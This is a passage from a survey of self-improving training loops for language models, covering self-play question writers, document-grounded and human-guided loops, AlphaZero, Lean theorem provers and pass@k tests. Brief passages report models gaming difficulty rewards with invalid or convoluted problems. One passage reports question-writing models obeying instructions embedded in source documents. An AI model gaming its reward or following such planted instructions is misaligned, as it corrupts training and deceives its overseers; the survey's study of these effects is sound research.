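Suppose the questions in one round are 80% algebra and 20% geometry, and only the subject is being predicted. Using those proportions, it takes 0.32 bits to encode the subject of an algebra question and 2.32 for a geometry question, an average of 0.72. If the next round is half algebra and half geometry, the average with the same code rises to 1.32 bits, a gain of 0.60. If the mixture stays the same, the gain is zero. If the next round is 95% algebra, the gain is −0.30 bits because the questions have become more predictable. A negative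 gain can therefore be a sign that the loop is producing a narrower range of questions.

Wang and colleagues build their method, ATRI, on this measure. Within a round, ATRI gives more weight to questions and answers that are harder for the small model to predict than the previous round's average. It also uses the measure to decide when to stop, ending training once the gain has been below 10% of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

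In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round three and then fluctuated around zero. The rule would probably have stopped training at round four, when accuracy peaked. For the six methods tested, the gain first fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Applying the rule to those runs raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage point of what was possible by using the test answers to choose the best round. The rule added about 2% to the computation for an 8-billion-weight model.

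A stopping rule can only preserve existing gains. On seven mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 50.2 without either part of ATRI, 52.5 with the stopping rule alone and 53.6 with both. ATRI's other part, the extra weight on unfamiliar material, therefore accounts for only about a point of the final score. It also risks favoring invalid questions, because the measure detects novelty rather than quality. Unusual wording is hard for the small model to predict, so it counts as new information even when the question is invalid.

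## Experiments that add outside material to the loop

Closed loops such as R-Zero improve for a few rounds and then decline. An obvious remedy is to keep adding text that the model didn't write. Wei Liu and colleagues argue that a lasting loop needs this outside information. They say it also needs growing capacity, meaning a larger model or more computation per answer, because a model of fixed size can extract only so much structure from its data. Finally, all the roles need to improve together, so that the questions and verdicts keep up with the solver.

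### The case for outside information

To support this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Absolute Zero's coding tasks for nine rounds with no outside text. For each round, they estimated the tasks' epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a limited learner can extract from them. They made the estimate by training a model on the tasks and adding up how much harder each token was to predict on first reading than after training.

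The solver's reward rose on all three types of task. On tasks that ask for an input that gives a required output, it went from 0.15 to 0.94. Epiplexity didn't rise with the reward. For tasks that ask for a program, the nine estimates, in thousands of bits, were 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77 and 474. Wei Liu and colleagues conclude that a rising reward can hide a lack of new structure. But the estimates jump between two levels, one about six times the other, which looks more like an artefact of the measurement than a change in the tasks. The procedure takes its reading at whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so a small change in which pass is selected might cause the jumps.

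This run does not directly test any of the three requirements, because no comparison run adds outside information, enlarges the model or improves the roles together. A separate experiment relevant to capacity varied the size of the model that learns from a fixed set of tasks. The extractable structure rose with size up to a point and then fell, but no model grew during a loop.

They rely on SPICE, a system that writes questions from documents, for outside information. They argue that a fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because the loop would eventually retrain on the same material. They propose having the model search for documents that address its current failures, but they haven't tried this.

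### Questions written from documents

In *SPICE* (Bo Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both questioner and solver. The questioner writes a question whose answer it takes from a document, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The questioner's reward is highest when the solver is right half of the time.

One passage in their collection gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the model used it to ask for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later it wrote a question that tests geometry as well as recall. It asked for the distance to a star as wide as the Sun, seen from an alien planet whose moon is as wide as ours, is 374,000 km away, and exactly covers the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or 150 million km, which is the distance from the Earth to the Sun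 given in the passage.

The collection held 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general, and training ran for 640 short rounds. The table shows average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Base | R-Zero | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 32.4 |

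The OctoThinker-8B row warrants caution because the table may contain a mistake. On seven of the 11 tests, SPICE's score exactly equals the best score among the other methods, and that many ties would be surprising by chance.

Besides lacking documents, R-Zero uses a different training algorithm and reward from SPICE, and its scores come from its best point within five rounds. The reward seems to matter little, since SPICE with R-Zero's reward still averaged 43.6 on Qwen3-4B. A better comparison is between SPICE with and without documents, which reached 43.9 and 40.7 on the same model. The loop without documents therefore accounts for 4.9 of the 8.1 points gained. The remaining 3.2 points are the most direct estimate available of what documents add, though the full method scored a point lower in this comparison than in the main results, which gives some idea of the noise.

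Training with documents doesn't always beat a closed loop. When a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the questions from the same documents, Qwen3-8B scored only 45.6, slightly below R-Zero.

### A small share of human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Wenhao Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds human examples to R-Zero to make R-Few. The examples are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The questioner gets up to five of them before it writes a new question. The solver trains on them along with the model's own questions, whose answers still come from a majority vote.

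Training ran for ten rounds, each with 5 steps for the questioner and 10 for the solver. The scores are averages over nine tests. The last column shows General-Reasoner, a model that other researchers trained on all of WebInstruct with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Model | Base | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | General-Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
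| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the data did slightly better than General-Reasoner with all of it. On the smaller model, R-Few closed less than half of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner.

The human examples may not account for all of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero. R-Few also gives the questioner some initial training in the required format and selects the solver's questions by a new method. On the mathematics tests, the 8-billion-weight model averaged 71.0 with R-Few and 67.6 with R-Zero, a lead of 3.4 points. Removing either the format training or the new selection method lowered the average by 1.9 points, even with the human examples still in place. Wenhao Yu and colleagues didn't test R-Few with both of these features but without the human examples.

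The evidence about the questions themselves is clearer. In R-Zero, their variety, measured by pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. This measure later rose again, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. With human examples, both variety and length stayed steady.

The size of any advantage from outside material depends on who runs the closed loop. On the nine tests that both papers use, R-Zero with Qwen3-4B averaged 46.6 when Bo Liu and colleagues ran it and 48.2 when Wenhao Yu and colleagues did. SPICE scored 51.4 on those tests, so its lead is 4.8 points by the first measurement and 3.2 by the second.

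### Questions chosen for their effect on a target

Rewards based on difficulty can favour faulty questions, as R-Zero's did. *INFUSER* (Siyu Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a question if training on it is expected to improve the solver on a chosen set of target questions.

In each round, they calculate a vector g, which points in the direction the solver's weights would have to move for it to do better on the target questions. For each new question, they calculate u, the direction in which training on that question would move the weights. The questioner's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and u, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a small step, the improvement on the target questions is approximately the step's length times the length of g times this cosine, so training on a question with a negative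 reward should make the solver worse at them.

The outside material consists of 12,260 passages from science textbooks and 800 target questions with correct answers from the science part of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The solver never trains on the target questions, and the questioner never sees them. Training lasted 100 rounds. The results below are averages over 14 tests, from three runs of INFUSER and one run each of R-Zero and Absolute Zero.

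| Model | Base | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | INFUSER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.0 | 32.0 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Absolute Zero uses no documents, only the results of running programs in Python, and it comes within 0.6 points of INFUSER on the smaller model and 1.5 points on the larger.

The questions seem to have become harder during training while remaining answerable. Siyu Chen and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, and to the untrained Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4's lead grew from 5.0 points at the start to 13.6 by round 90.

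They also tested the ingredients separately on Qwen3-8B. The table shows gains over the base model in points.

| What the solver trained on | Mathematics and physics | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INFUSER's questions | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Textbook questions from a frozen copy of the base model | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Textbook questions from a frozen 32-billion-weight model | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| The 800 target questions alone | 6.1 | 5.8 |

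INFUSER's figures in the table match the best of its three runs, so the table may overstate how much training the questioner helps in mathematics. In mathematics and physics combined, the other two runs gained 6.8 and 2.2 points, which brings the three-run average to 5.4, below the 6.1 points from simply training on the 800 target questions. In general reasoning, the three-run average is 6.2, barely above the 6.0 with a frozen questioner. The alternatives had only one run each, so their figures are uncertain too, and the experiment doesn't establish that the elaborate reward beats the simpler options.

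Siyu Chen and colleagues object that training directly on the target questions leads to memorisation. A model trained this way scored 86.5% on the 800 questions it was trained on and 38.4% on 9,038 others from the same source. INFUSER scored 41.9% and 39.2% on the same two sets. The directly trained model clearly memorised its training questions, but it scored only 0.8 points below INFUSER on the new ones.

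The weakest of the three INFUSER runs had come to give answers of about 800 tokens, too short for hard mathematics. To prevent this, the researchers added 10,000 competition problems with known answers and made half of the target questions mathematical. The average score for mathematics and physics rose from 31.5 to 32.5, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.8 points to 0.5. General reasoning dropped from 40.6 to 39.4, probably because the solver now saw only about half as many science passages. Outside material may therefore affect results partly by changing how long the model reasons.

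### How much material a loop needs

In all three papers, R-Zero alone achieved about 40% to 80% of the gain that the loop with outside material achieved. A loop therefore doesn't need outside material for a first improvement. Outside material would instead help by raising the level at which a loop stalls or by preventing the later decline.

Only R-Few directly tests how the number of human examples affects the score. The first 2,300 examples, together with R-Few's other changes, added 1.7 points to R-Zero's score on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger. Another 9,300 examples added 0.8 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger. R-Few gives the number of examples as a percentage of WebInstruct, not of each round's training data, so its percentages can't be compared with the fresh shares in the mathematical models.

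In INFUSER, using too few target questions was worse than using none. Qwen3-4B averaged 33.15 with a frozen questioner and no target questions. Training the questioner lowered the average to 32.14 with 100 target questions and 32.41 with 200, but raised it to 33.30 with 400 and 33.54 with 800. A small sample can train the questioner in the wrong direction. But the differences are small for single runs, and the textbook passages with a frozen questioner provided over 90% of the best gain.

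None of the runs shows how long a given supply of outside material lasts. INFUSER drew 128 passages in each of 100 rounds, so it used each passage about once on average. SPICE reused its documents a few times. R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps, while the ten-round run in which R-Zero fell below its starting score had roughly 150. Testing the claim that a fixed collection eventually runs out would require much longer runs, with collections of several sizes.

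### Why the material helps

A document could help by supplying facts the model lacks, prompting more varied questions, or providing more reliable answers. A loop with documents may also simply train for longer.

To isolate the effect of new facts, researchers could run the same loop on two sets of documents matched for subject and style, one containing facts the base model already knows and the other containing facts it doesn't. Nobody has done this, but Bo Liu and colleagues compared documents on different subjects. With only mathematical documents, Qwen3-4B gained about 13 points on mathematics tests and 2 on general reasoning. With only general documents, it gained about 4 points on mathematics and 9 on general reasoning. The subject clearly matters, but competition mathematics requires few obscure facts, so the mathematics gains seem more likely to come from practice on suitable questions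 than from new knowledge.

An experiment could separate the effect of varied questions from that of reliable answers by keeping the questions written from documents but replacing the documents' answers with the solver's majority vote. Whatever advantage remained over a closed loop of the same length would come from the questions, and the rest from the answers. None of the three teams ran this experiment. R-Few comes closest because majority votes supply the answers to its new questions, but its solver also trains on human questions with their original answers.

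There is separate evidence that outside examples increase variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Zhiyin Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 requests each and measured variety by the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. The best score without examples was 12.0. Guided by 175 human-written examples, the best method scored 29.1, higher than the 20.0 of the examples themselves. Yu and colleagues didn't train models on the two sets of requests, so this doesn't show that the extra variety improves a solver.

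Outside documents may be neither necessary nor sufficient for variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) tries to get variety from self-play alone. It traces hidden repetition to penalties that, like R-Zero's, compare only the wording of questions and only within one batch, which lets old types return in later rounds. R-Quest kept its gains for ten rounds without documents, though it used some labels from a stronger model. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) reports that models writing questions from documents soon run out of new passages to ask about and concentrate on a few prominent ones, guided by headings and markup. The models also tended to obey instructions that happened to appear in the text. Removing such passages cut this from 88% of cases to 13%.

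Evidence that reliable checks matter comes mainly from loops that don't use documents, such as the programming experiments in which Pu and colleagues removed the check that runs each program. Checking against a document is less reliable than running a program, because the questioner can misread the document or ask something it doesn't answer. Siyu Chen and colleagues say that many of INFUSER's questions and answers still contain errors.

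To control for extra training, Bo Liu and colleagues ran the same loop without documents for the same number of steps. The 3.2-point difference on Qwen3-4B comes from this comparison, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain SPICE's whole gain. But removing the documents removes the facts, the prompts for new questions and the source of the answers all at once, so the comparison can't show which of them the loop was missing.

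## Loops with exact checkers and problems of rising difficulty

Most of the loops described so far made the bulk of their gains in the first round or two. A few others have kept improving for dozens of rounds or, in board games, for hundreds of thousands of training steps. These few all had a supply of problems that got harder as the model got better, and most had a checker that doesn't make mistakes.

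### Search as a source of better training targets

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, and used no human games. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and the search has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.

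Suppose the network gives 60% to capturing a pawn, 30% to a defensive move and 10% to a third move. The search tries the capture first, finds a reply that wins the queen, and spends most of its remaining simulations on the defensive move. If 100 simulations end up split 15, 75 and 10, then π is 15%, 75% and 10%. When the game is over, the rules give its result z, and training lowers

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

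plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with the defensive move and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

This is the expert iteration of Anthony and colleagues. It avoids a problem that stopped many later loops, in which language models filtered their own answers and the benefit of filtering vanished within a few rounds. In AlphaZero, a better network also improves the next search, so the search can keep finding better moves than the network alone until play is close to perfect. The results of finished games correct the network's estimates of v, but each game yields only one result, compared with a training target π for every move. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective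 Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this can slow the learning of v.

Self-play also sets the difficulty, because both players use the same network and so stay evenly matched. A win or loss carries the most information when the two results are about equally likely. But training only against one's current self can lead to overfitting, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, replaced its player only when the new one won 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped that test and kept updating one network.

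AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about 300,000 steps, or four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. Since the loop began with random play, hardly any of this improvement can be amplification in a practical sense. If a strong game required finding the one good move among 30 at each of 40 turns, random play would produce one about once in 10⁵⁹ games.

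### From short sums to long ones

Most tasks have no opponent to set the difficulty, so someone has to design the order of problems. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) did this for arithmetic, text copying and mazes. Most of their models were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only 14 million weights and no pretraining.

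In the main addition experiment, the model first trained on 2 million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, a program wrote 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, and the model answered them. The model then trained on all the data so far, including these unchecked answers, with half of the examples drawn from the newest batch. It reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums, which takes about 84 rounds at one digit per round. A similar loop increased the length of text a model could copy from 10 characters to over 120 in about 100 rounds.

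These sums had their digits written in reverse order, which makes the task much easier because a model that starts with the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. With digits in the usual order, the model started from 10 digits and reached about 75 after 60 rounds, and it needed a filter to do so. The paper's abstract reports progress from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, which seems to combine the two experiments.

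The method requires a model that can solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on. The model could not do this for multiplication when it gave only the answer, so Lee and colleagues had it write out the intermediate steps.

### How errors build up, and how the filters work

If each round copied its predecessor's errors and added 1% of its own, only 43% of the answers would be right after 84 rounds. Accuracy on the reversed sums was far higher, so training must have removed many of the errors. But errors did build up on harder tasks without a filter, where accuracy on normal addition collapsed within ten rounds and accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, in which wrong answers at one length lead the model to produce even more wrong answers at the next.

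They inserted mistakes into the training data for reversed addition to test how much error the loop could tolerate. The model failed once errors passed a certain level, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Random wrong answers did less harm than systematic ones, such as answers with missing digits. This fits the finding by Wilson and colleagues that scattered wrong labels largely cancel out while shared errors don't. The model also became more likely to repeat the wrong answers it had trained on, but it could still progress to longer sums.

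One filter discards any answer that is much shorter than the longest in its batch. Wrong answers are often too short because the model drops digits or skips steps, whereas correct answers in a batch should have about the same length because the sums do. This filter alone was enough for normal addition.

The other filter is a vote among models trained separately from different random seeds. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of five- and six-digit numbers, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the loop progressed from five-digit to nine-digit factors with near-perfect accuracy by round 31.

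### What "exponential" improvement means here

Lee and colleagues trained a model on sums one digit longer each round and measured how many digits beyond that it could handle with at least 99% accuracy. This margin grew roughly linearly over the rounds, so a model that had reached longer sums could add more digits in the next round. The researchers tried a schedule that added as many digits each round as the margin allowed.

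If the margin were always 10% of the current length, for example, going from 16 to 100 digits would take 20 rounds instead of 84. This growth by a constant factor is what the paper calls exponential. In multiplication, the faster schedule reached ten-digit factors in 19 rounds, compared with 41 at the standard pace.

These gains speed up, and a model is very unlikely to get a 100-digit sum right by luck, so this is one of the clearest cases of compounding in a loop without an answer check. But the faster schedule did use true answers, because the researchers chose each step by measuring accuracy on test problems. The exponential growth is also in the length of the problems, not the range of skills. Adding 100-digit numbers uses the same procedure as adding 20-digit ones, so the model has learned to apply one skill more reliably to longer inputs.

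### Formal proof and where expert iteration stalls

Mathematics has a much wider range of problems, and for formal proofs it also has an exact checker. In a language such as Lean, the statement and its proof are both code, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows. Expert iteration for a prover works much like STaR, with Lean selecting the valid proofs. Lean rejects a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer, which an answer key would accept.

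Nagashima (2019), in *Designing Game of Theorems*, points out that theorem proving isn't a two-player game by default. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) argues that the main role of self-play is to provide problems of suitable difficulty, and that people can do this directly by supplying statements without proofs. When the statements varied enough in difficulty, plain expert iteration solved progressively harder problems.

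A simplified calculation suggests why the easier problems help. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it finds the whole proof about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 50%, it finds the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. Without the easier problems, it may never get a first success to learn from.

Large runs of expert iteration have stalled in this way. Zijian Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU days on LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems translated into Lean, and proved 13.2% of its statements. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that 98.5% of the computation in that run's proof search produced no proof. In one of their own experiments, after the model had proved about 11% of the statements, only 131 of 2.5 million further attempts on the rest succeeded, which is too few proofs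 for training on them to change the model much.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, used a much larger supply of problems. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's training method, with Lean in place of the rules of a game. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of Gemini translated about a million human-written problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove statements. Because disproofs are allowed, a statement that became false in translation can still be useful for training.

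At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. During the contest it wrote variations of each problem, in effect a small set of graded exercises, and kept training on its proofs of them until it found a full solution. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. The 2024 announcement gives no scores by round, so readers can't tell from it how much the repeated training added.

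### Letting the model write conjectures

Dong and Ma designed STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) to get past the stall without collecting more problems. One model acts as both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, it receives a statement it has already proved, along with the proof and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a related statement. For example, given that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n of at least 1.

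The prover attempts each conjecture 32 times, alongside the statements in the collection that remain unproved. The conjecturer then trains on conjectures that the prover proved between one and eight times. The proof must use the given lemma, and a filter removes conjectures that are long compared with their shortest proof, because these tend to be needlessly complicated. Conjectures that resemble the unproved statements get more weight, so that the loop doesn't drift into a single topic. Dong and Ma periodically retrain the model from its starting point on all the valid proofs so far.

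After 48 rounds, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The earlier 13.2% came from a different model and a different kind of search, so it isn't a fair baseline. But STP improved faster than expert iteration when both started from the same checkpoint and made the same number of attempts per round. The conjectures gave it far more to learn from. In the experiment with 131 successes, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

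The 28.5% score also understates the prover's performance, because many of the unproved statements appear to be unprovable. The researchers examined 20 of them and judged only seven provable. Sixteen of the 20 were accurate translations, so most of the unprovable ones came from problems that were already faulty, for example because they left out an assumption. If the same share of all the unproved statements is provable, a perfect prover would score about 54%, though the small sample means the plausible range is 39% to 69%.

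### Why conjectures degrade

The gains from these loops level off even when Lean checks every proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the conjecturer, whose reward depends mainly on how hard its problems are for the solver. Over a long run, it learns to write convoluted statements that are hard but not useful for training. In one of their runs, more than 80% of the new problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B".

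Their remedy is a third role, the guide, which scores how relevant a new problem is to a particular unsolved target and how cleanly it is stated. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × guide score,

or zero if the solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A tangled problem that the solver manages once in eight attempts earns 0.09 if the guide gives it 0.1. A clean problem that it manages half the time earns 0.45 if the guide gives it 0.9. The guide is a copy of the starting model and doesn't change during the loop.

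The test used 3,323 problems and a prover with 7 billion weights. In fewer than 80 rounds, the guided loop solved more problems than the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning was projected to ever solve, based on a curve fitted to that version's progress. The guided loop's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. This type of curve always levels off, so it cannot show whether a loop would keep improving forever.

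After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times as large, solved with four attempts per problem. This is weaker evidence of general ability than it seems, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked, and the smaller model had by then made 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes.

Bailey and colleagues found two other reasons the loop can stall. With a fixed conjecturer, the solver soon exhausted the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write. With one common form of reinforcement learning, the solver's attempts became too alike. If all eight attempts at a problem fail or all eight succeed, the conjecturer learns little about which problems are at the right level.

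The number of theorems a model can prove is a poor measure of progress in such a loop. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network and links two of them if any prover would do about equally well on both. It shows that the number of provable theorems can grow exponentially over rounds if the network is well connected, meaning that at least a fixed share of the links from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group. A branching tree meets this condition, but a simple chain doesn't.

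Such growth can still be trivial. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible sums by 100, so a model that learns to add slightly longer numbers gains an enormous number of new "theorems". Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the theorems that lie within a few links of something the model can prove, so that knowledge spread over different areas counts for more.

### Problems made from failed attempts

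*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) creates problems of graded difficulty, partly from the prover's own failed proofs. A Lean command extracts the unfinished parts of a failed proof, which become new and usually easier problems. The negation of each one is also added, in case the original is false. Separately, another language model writes easier versions of problems that the prover can't solve and harder versions of those it can.

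The prover also receives Lean's error messages, which carry much more information than a yes-or-no verdict, and uses them to revise its proofs. Removing the messages clearly lowered performance. With 32 attempts per problem, the 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which had supplied much of the smaller model's early training data, solved 82.4%.

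Lin and colleagues trained their model in a few stages rather than a long loop, and their main experiments don't isolate the effect of using problems of rising difficulty. Late in training, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems solved within 32 attempts fell. To counter this, they averaged the new weights with the old ones, much as Yuan and colleagues did.

On PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, STP solved 8 of 644 problems in early 2025, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 that summer. By September 2026, several systems had solved all 672 problems in an expanded version (*Numina Fuse*, 2026). Repeated self-training does not account for all of that progress, because the leading provers also use elaborate search and teams of agents when they answer.

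### What each loop received from outside

| Loop | Source of problems | Check on answers | What raises the difficulty | Other outside help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Its own games | Rules of the game | An opponent that improves in step | No human games |
| Addition and multiplication | A program | None; filters only | A schedule set by the researchers | 2 million correct answers for addition |
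| AlphaProof | About a million human problems | Lean | A varied collection, plus variations on targets | A pretrained model |
| STP | About 89,000 translated human problems, plus conjectures | Lean | Rewards for barely provable conjectures | Human proofs and a model already trained to write proofs |
| Guided self-play | 3,323 translated human problems, plus conjectures | Lean | Problems aimed at unsolved targets | OpenAI models to remove faulty problems and write examples for the guide |
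| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Human problems, plus variants | Lean | Easier and harder variants | Proofs and translations from stronger models |

AlphaZero needed the least outside help, largely because fixed rules provide both the problems and the verdicts. The provers had an equally strict check but still depended on human mathematics for their problems and starting models. Dong and Ma aimed for a loop that could improve indefinitely without more data, but their 48 rounds show only that generated conjectures can delay a plateau considerably.

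### Tasks without an exact checker

The arithmetic results show that a loop can run for a long time without an exact checker. In the maze experiments, Lee and colleagues found that a vote among three models worked about as well as a program that checked the proposed paths. They also found that checking whether each move was legal helped much more than checking only whether the path ended in the right place. A partial check of the steps may therefore help when the final answer is hard to judge.

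But those tasks were unusually favourable. Each problem had one right answer, the models started with millions of correct examples, and a program could produce new problems at exactly the next level of difficulty. Self-training with majority voting on ordinary mathematics questions eventually collapsed without such a schedule of rising difficulty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that most real-world tasks have no comparable measure of difficulty.

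Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but formal proof training also depends on judging whether a statement is a faithful translation and a useful exercise, which Lean can't do. Lin and colleagues report that more than 80% of a sample of unsolved problems in an older dataset had translation errors. The provers can use imperfect judges here because a badly chosen problem mostly wastes computation, whereas a wrongly accepted proof would train the model on an error. A loop for programming could work similarly, with a model choosing the tasks and tests checking the code, as long as the tests are thorough.

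For proofs written in ordinary language, a trained model can replace Lean as the checker. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 model, using such a verifier and a search over candidate proofs, scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 US olympiad. Strong results in mathematics therefore don't require exact checking. But the system combines training with a large search when it answers, so its scores don't show whether gains would last over many rounds of training against a fallible judge. In the theory of biased verifiers, a model that trains for long enough takes on the verifier's errors.

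Work such as setting a research agenda meets these conditions less well. Its results can take months, and it has no obvious sequence of slightly harder exercises. Chen and colleagues add that better verification would solve only part of the problem, because someone must first choose what is worth evaluating.

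## Tests of whether repeated training lets a model solve new problems

To test whether repeated training does more than make a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, researchers compare the trained model's pass@k with the base model's at small and large k. Often the trained model leads at k = 1, but the base model overtakes it as k grows.

Two problems are enough to produce such a crossover. Suppose training raises the per-sample success rate from 20% to 90% on one problem and lowers it from 3% to 0% on the other.

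| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.5% | 45% |
| 7 | 49% | 50% |
| 8 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% |

With 100 attempts, the base model is nearly certain to solve the first problem too, so the trained model's reliability no longer gives it an advantage. The trained model never solves the second problem, no matter how many attempts it gets.

The fall in success rate from 3% to 0% is plausible because reinforcement learning often samples only eight answers per problem. At 3%, all eight are wrong 78% of the time, which leaves no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and can eliminate the rare correct answers.

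### Crossovers in mathematics, code and vision

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards. In almost every test, the trained versions led when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming tasks and mathematics problems with pictures.

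In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's helped only slightly, so reduced randomness explains only part of the drop in pass@256.

The test can detect new abilities. A model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning only selects among those the base model already has. They have little direct evidence that the base model could already produce the solutions of the models trained with reinforcement learning, because they measured the probability it assigned to those solutions on only two problems.

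Smaller experiments also found little evidence that training lets a model solve new problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a small Qwen model got right only after a short training run. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems with 64 attempts each and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. The team assumed that more training would produce similar results, and acknowledges in the guide that it did not test the best-known method for long runs.

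### What prolonged training changed

Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) developed a method called ProRL. As Strozzi summarises it, they trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks and raised pass@k across the whole range. The trained model also solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer one so that the model could keep changing.

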